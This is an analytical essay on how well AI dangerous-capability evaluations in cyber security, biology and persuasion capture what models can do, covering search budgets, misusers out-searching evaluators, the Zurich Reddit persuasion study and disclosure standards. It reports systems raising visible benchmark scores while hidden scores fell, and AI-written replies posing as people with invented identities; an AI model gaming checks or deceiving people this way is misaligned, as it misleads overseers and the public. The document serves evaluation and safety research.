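*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving across that range, though the gains eventually shrank. The paper measures progress in Elo points, the rating used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

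Repeating a task gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in the budget. To see why, suppose one person makes a single attempt and another makes ten, all with the same system. Each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the second person has the best one ten times out of eleven. That helps only if the second person can tell which of the ten attempts to use.

Extra effort may achieve little when nobody can tell whether an answer is good. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that performance stopped improving as runs got longer. Making more attempts also had limited value, because the models could produce a good answer but fail to recognise it as the one to submit. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), an agent's success rate on one benchmark fell from 83.3 to 80.6 per cent when it had eight times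 as many candidate plans and actions to choose from. A drop that small could be chance, but the result showed no gain.

Searching for a higher score can make the real result worse. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tested AI systems on improving machine-learning methods and scored the results both in settings the systems could see and in hidden ones. Two of the most intensive approaches, an evolutionary search and further training during the task, maintained or raised the visible scores while the hidden scores fell. A long search for laboratory plans that score well on a rubric could fail in the same way.

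This objection has two replies. First, weak feedback can still be useful. The reward model for persuasion modestly increased the effect on new participants. Second, testers can search where feedback is good and apply what they learn elsewhere. Wei and colleagues distinguish the computing an attacker uses to prepare an agent from the computing used during an attack, and note that preparation generally improves skills that carry over to other tasks. A biology tester could similarly use old experiments with known faults to build software that helps novices describe what went wrong, then test the finished software in a single laboratory trial.

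The evidence that a deeper search finds more capability is strong in cyber security and moderate in persuasion. Nobody has yet shown that it would in laboratory biology.

### Could someone else search more deeply?

An ability that nobody can find or use is not much of a danger. What matters is whether a misuser could draw out more than the evaluator did. The formula used earlier for choosing the best of *k* candidates can express this:

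shortfall = σ × [r_m × m(k_m) − r_e × m(k_e)]

The subscripts stand for the misuser and the evaluator, and *r* is again the correlation between a person's check and the truth. The formula assumes that both people choose from similar candidates.

An evaluator who picks the best of 1,000 candidates, using a check that correlates 0.5 with their true quality, gains 1.62 standard deviations. A misuser with a perfect check needs only 12 candidates to match this. But a novice whose judgement correlates 0.1 with true quality gains only 0.32 standard deviations from 1,000 candidates. The shortfall is then negative, so the evaluation overstates what the novice could achieve.

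The best objection to the premise is that novices in the computer-based biology study were poor judges of a model's answers. However, a misuser can benefit from someone else's search. An honest researcher with a good laboratory might publish a prompt or software that makes a model much more helpful, and a novice could use it without being able to check the results. If a developer lets people download a model, they can also keep trying new methods on it for years after the evaluation ends.

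The people concerned can check very different things.

| Domain | Evaluator | Misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Whole attacks on a simulated network, reset after each run | Programs and copies of a target, as often as they like; a live network only until someone stops them |
| Biology | Written answers, computer tasks and harmless stand-ins | A novice: very little; a well-equipped laboratory: experiments that an evaluator may not run |
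| Persuasion | Opinions and small donations, with consent and a control group | Clicks, donations and vote totals, from people who don't know they are being tested |

In cyber security, an intruder on a live network can't reset the target as an evaluator can, but the intruder does learn how the real defences and staff respond. The intruder may also have more money to spend than the evaluator. Wei and colleagues point out that cyber attacks can be profitable enough to cover the cost of even very large amounts of computing.

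A political campaign has a different advantage, its size. Suppose 1.0 per cent of the people who receive one message donate, and 1.1 per cent donate after receiving another. Detecting that difference would take about 163,000 recipients per message, by the formula used for the laboratory trial. At $5 a participant, a trial of that size would cost more than $1.6 million. A campaign with a large mailing list would get the same information from messages it was going to send anyway.

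Clicks are only a proxy for votes, however, and a campaign can't see how any one person voted. Vote totals depend on many things besides the messages, and they arrive too late to improve the messages for that election. A campaign can therefore test many messages to find those that bring in clicks and money, but it will be much less certain whether they win votes.

In biology, misusers who run a well-equipped laboratory can check the most, but they may need the least help because they already have much of the expertise that a novice lacks. Their experiments also still take days or months. However, a dozen accurate results may be more useful than a thousand rubric scores, and an evaluator can't legally or safely copy every experiment these misusers might run. Many other people have some laboratory training and could check part of a model's advice. The novice trial provides little evidence about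 them because its participants had almost no hands-on experience.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested persuasion on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where posters award "deltas" to replies that change their minds. The deltas gave the researchers feedback from members of the public who didn't know they were in an experiment. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers replies to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025.

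For each post, language models wrote 16 replies, and another model picked one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it was posted. Each post was randomly assigned one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the poster's earlier comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

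| Reply | Share that won a delta | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13 to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12 to 23% |
| Trained on past winners | 9% | 5 to 14% |
| Human users' comments | 3% | 2 to 3% |

The AI replies won deltas three to six times as often as human ones, but the comparison was not randomized. Human users chose which posts to answer, and the researchers left out posts that needed recent knowledge. Some of the AI accounts also posed as people with invented histories, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The results may therefore partly reflect these false identities.

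Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, criticise the study for not controlling for bots, trolls, deleted posts or the way the forum awards deltas. Deletions are a serious problem, because they led the researchers to discard 583 of the 1,061 posts. If the three groups were about the same size and none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the overall success rate would fall from roughly 15 per cent to under 7. That is still above the human rate, so deletions alone probably don't explain the difference. A delta also shows only that someone publicly acknowledged a good argument, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether people kept their new opinions.

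The experiment is good evidence that people willing to ignore consent can get field feedback, but much weaker evidence that this feedback helps them search. The group using the model trained on past winners did worst, but it was also the only group that relied on a single model, so the training may not be the cause. The results were also too noisy to rank the two best methods. Distinguishing a success rate of 17 per cent from one of 18 per cent would take about 22,700 usable posts for each method, or more than 30 years at the team's pace.

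A less careful operator could post much more, but might soon lose the accounts. Even an online forum is partly stateful, since earlier posts can affect whether an account can keep posting. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts, and 21 of them had their posts hidden within two weeks.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after running it, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The researchers defended the secrecy by arguing that people who have agreed to take part behave differently from people who don't know that someone is trying to persuade them. This is a weakness of trials with consent. But the moderators said they would have refused permission, and they filed an ethics complaint.

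According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university first defended the project as valuable and low-risk, though its ethics commission had given the lead researcher a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the ethics committee had given the team non-binding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would send formal legal demands. The university began an investigation and promised stricter reviews.

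Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers decided not to publish their results and had apologised by late May. The figures therefore come from an unpublished draft that no journal has reviewed. A propagandist would not have had to answer to an ethics committee or had any reason to tell the moderators.

### Four sources of error

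Even if costly checking leads to shallow searches, they are only one of four reasons why scores may be misleading about the three domains.

The elicitation gap makes scores too low, and is the error that the four-premise argument is about.

When a test has weak construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the real task well, its score can overstate or understate the danger. Laboratory questions and undefended cyber ranges can overstate it. A test can understate it by being harder than the real task, for example if a novice must work alone when a real group could divide the work. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing how far a harmless substitute for a dangerous task can be trusted by checking whether scores on it predict performance on similar tasks. Researchers can check this for other harmless tasks, but they still have to assume that the result carries over to the dangerous one.

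Slow trials also produce results for models that have since been superseded. The novice trial's results appeared about six months after it ended, by which time developers had released newer models. Such results usually understate what current systems can do. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set.

The prediction from benchmark scores that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest would take this form:

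U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

U is the performance of people with the model divided by their performance without it, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is the weight on that score. Testers would fit the β values to past trials, then put in the new model's benchmark scores to predict U. The method is sensible, but it needs trials of many models. With only one or two laboratory trials, countless sets of β values would fit the data equally well. The method would also fail once new models all scored near the maximum on the benchmarks.

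The fourth possibility is that the scores are right, and models are better at tasks that machines can check. Jason Wei expects AI to have a "jagged edge" because developers can train it much more easily on those tasks. A neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and get a lot of information from each one. A program that grades code makes this possible, but an experiment that takes a week is too slow. If this explanation is correct, it would be a mistake to assume that a model with a low biology score has an undetected biology ability equal to its cyber ability.

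The training and shallow-search explanations predict many of the same results. Both are consistent with a model doing well on virology questions but helping little in a laboratory. Persuasion is a problem for the training explanation, because models out-argued elite debaters in text chat even though no program can confirm that someone has changed their mind. But developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, which may reward some of the qualities that make a reply persuasive.

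Testers could separate the two explanations with two sets of biology tasks that people find equally difficult, one that a program can check and one that only a laboratory can check. They would give the model accurate feedback and many attempts on both. If its results on the laboratory set caught up, a shallow search had been hiding its ability. If they stayed low, the difference in ability was probably real. On HealthBench, even oracle feedback brought no clear benefit, which suggests that feedback doesn't always remove the difference, but medical questions are only a rough guide to laboratory work.

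The table gives the likely direction of each error. "Judgement" marks the entries where the evidence is thin.

| Source of error | Cyber | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation gap | Understated, by an amount testers can partly measure | Understated for skilled users, unclear for novices (judgement) | Somewhat understated (judgement) |
| Weak construct validity | Overstated for well-defended targets (judgement) | Question sets overstate what novices can do in a laboratory (judgement) | Immediate ratings overstate lasting change; unclear for votes (judgement) |
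| Superseded models | Small, because testers can repeat a test within days | Laboratory results understated (judgement) | Somewhat understated (judgement) |
| Training on checkable tasks | High scores may be right (judgement) | Low laboratory scores may be right (judgement) | Unclear (judgement) |

These errors can cancel out. A biology question set might understate the knowledge an expert could get from a model and overstate what a novice could do with it. Calling the model's biological capability "understated" is therefore too vague without specifying whether the user is an expert or a novice.

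### Why cyber scores can be too low as well

Even when checking is easy, testers may not search far enough to find what a model can do. In AISI's narrow cyber tasks, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and the latest models did even better with more than 100 million. Results with a smaller limit would have looked complete, and a reader couldn't have told from them how much they understated the models' capability.

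Cyber testers, however, can measure this shortfall by raising the limit, running the same tasks again and seeing how much the score changes. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point at which a larger budget no longer helps a model solve harder tasks. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number and length of attempts until the results level off, and publish the evidence that they did.

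If a model's performance levels off under one method, that doesn't prove the model has reached its limit. *When Agents Slow Down* found that a single long run eventually gains so little from extra tokens that several separate runs would use them better. In the Princeton experiments, rewriting the prompt after each failure worked better than simply trying again. A tester should therefore check whether performance has levelled off under other methods too.

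A cyber tester can also afford enough runs to learn something when they all fail. If 300 independent runs of the same configuration fail, its true success rate is below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At $80 a run, the price of The Last Ones, those runs would cost $24,000. Paying novices for 300 failed laboratory attempts would cost more than $900,000 at the wage assumed earlier. Neither result would rule out success with a different configuration, but the cyber tester could afford to try several.

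### What a report should disclose

Readers can't judge whether a score understates a model's capability unless they know how hard the tester tried to raise it. A useful report would give the number of configurations tried, the attempts and tokens allowed for each, the expert time spent and how the tester chose the final configuration. It would also show how the score changed as effort increased.

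Developers have left out much of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Reed and colleagues applied them to three reports from the spring of 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None included full details of elicitation or a statement of what result would have shown its conclusions to be wrong. The reports predate the standard and were among the most detailed available. The checklist includes elicitation techniques and the number of runs, but it has no separate item for how many configurations the developer tried and rejected. It also doesn't yet cover uplift trials.

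The most useful measures of grader error are the share of failures that the grader passes and the share of successes that it misses. A single rate of agreement with experts combines the two, even though false passes do far more harm in a search for rare successes. Testers should measure both errors on the highest-scoring answers as well as on a random sample, because a search tends to find answers that fool the grader.

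A report should also give the exact model version and the dates of the test. If it relies on an older trial, readers need to know which model the participants used and how much better the new model does on related benchmarks.

The last item is the safety margin, the distance between the result and the level that would cause concern. GPT-6 Astra's predictions on the gene-carrier task fell 0.072 short of OpenAI's threshold. That margin means little without an estimate of the elicitation gap, because another month of elicitation might have added more than 0.072.

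Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger in human trials is worse than raising a false alarm, and recommend at least 95 per cent power. Reaching that power would increase the laboratory trial in the earlier example, where a model doubles a 5 per cent success rate, from about 860 people to 1,430. They also recommend equivalence tests, which show whether the data rule out an effect as large as a preset limit.

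A trial's conclusion can depend on the limit chosen, meaning the smallest effect that would cause concern. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example. The novice trial's interval for completing the core tasks rules out a fivefold improvement for those participants and models, but not a doubling. Developers who chose the limit after seeing the data could present the same trial as reassuring or inconclusive, so they should report when they chose it.

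A margin also shrinks as models improve. AISI earlier estimated, using the 2.5-million-token limit, that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would go from a quarter of the worrying time horizon to all of it in about nine months. If the true trend were 60 per cent steeper, as AISI's results with the larger limit suggest for recent models, the same margin would last about six months.

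Some of these details could help an attacker, especially the prompts and tools that worked best. Developers can still publish how much effort they used and the error rates, and show the rest to an outside reviewer. When Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM criteria, they accepted an outsider's confirmation in place of details a developer had withheld as sensitive.
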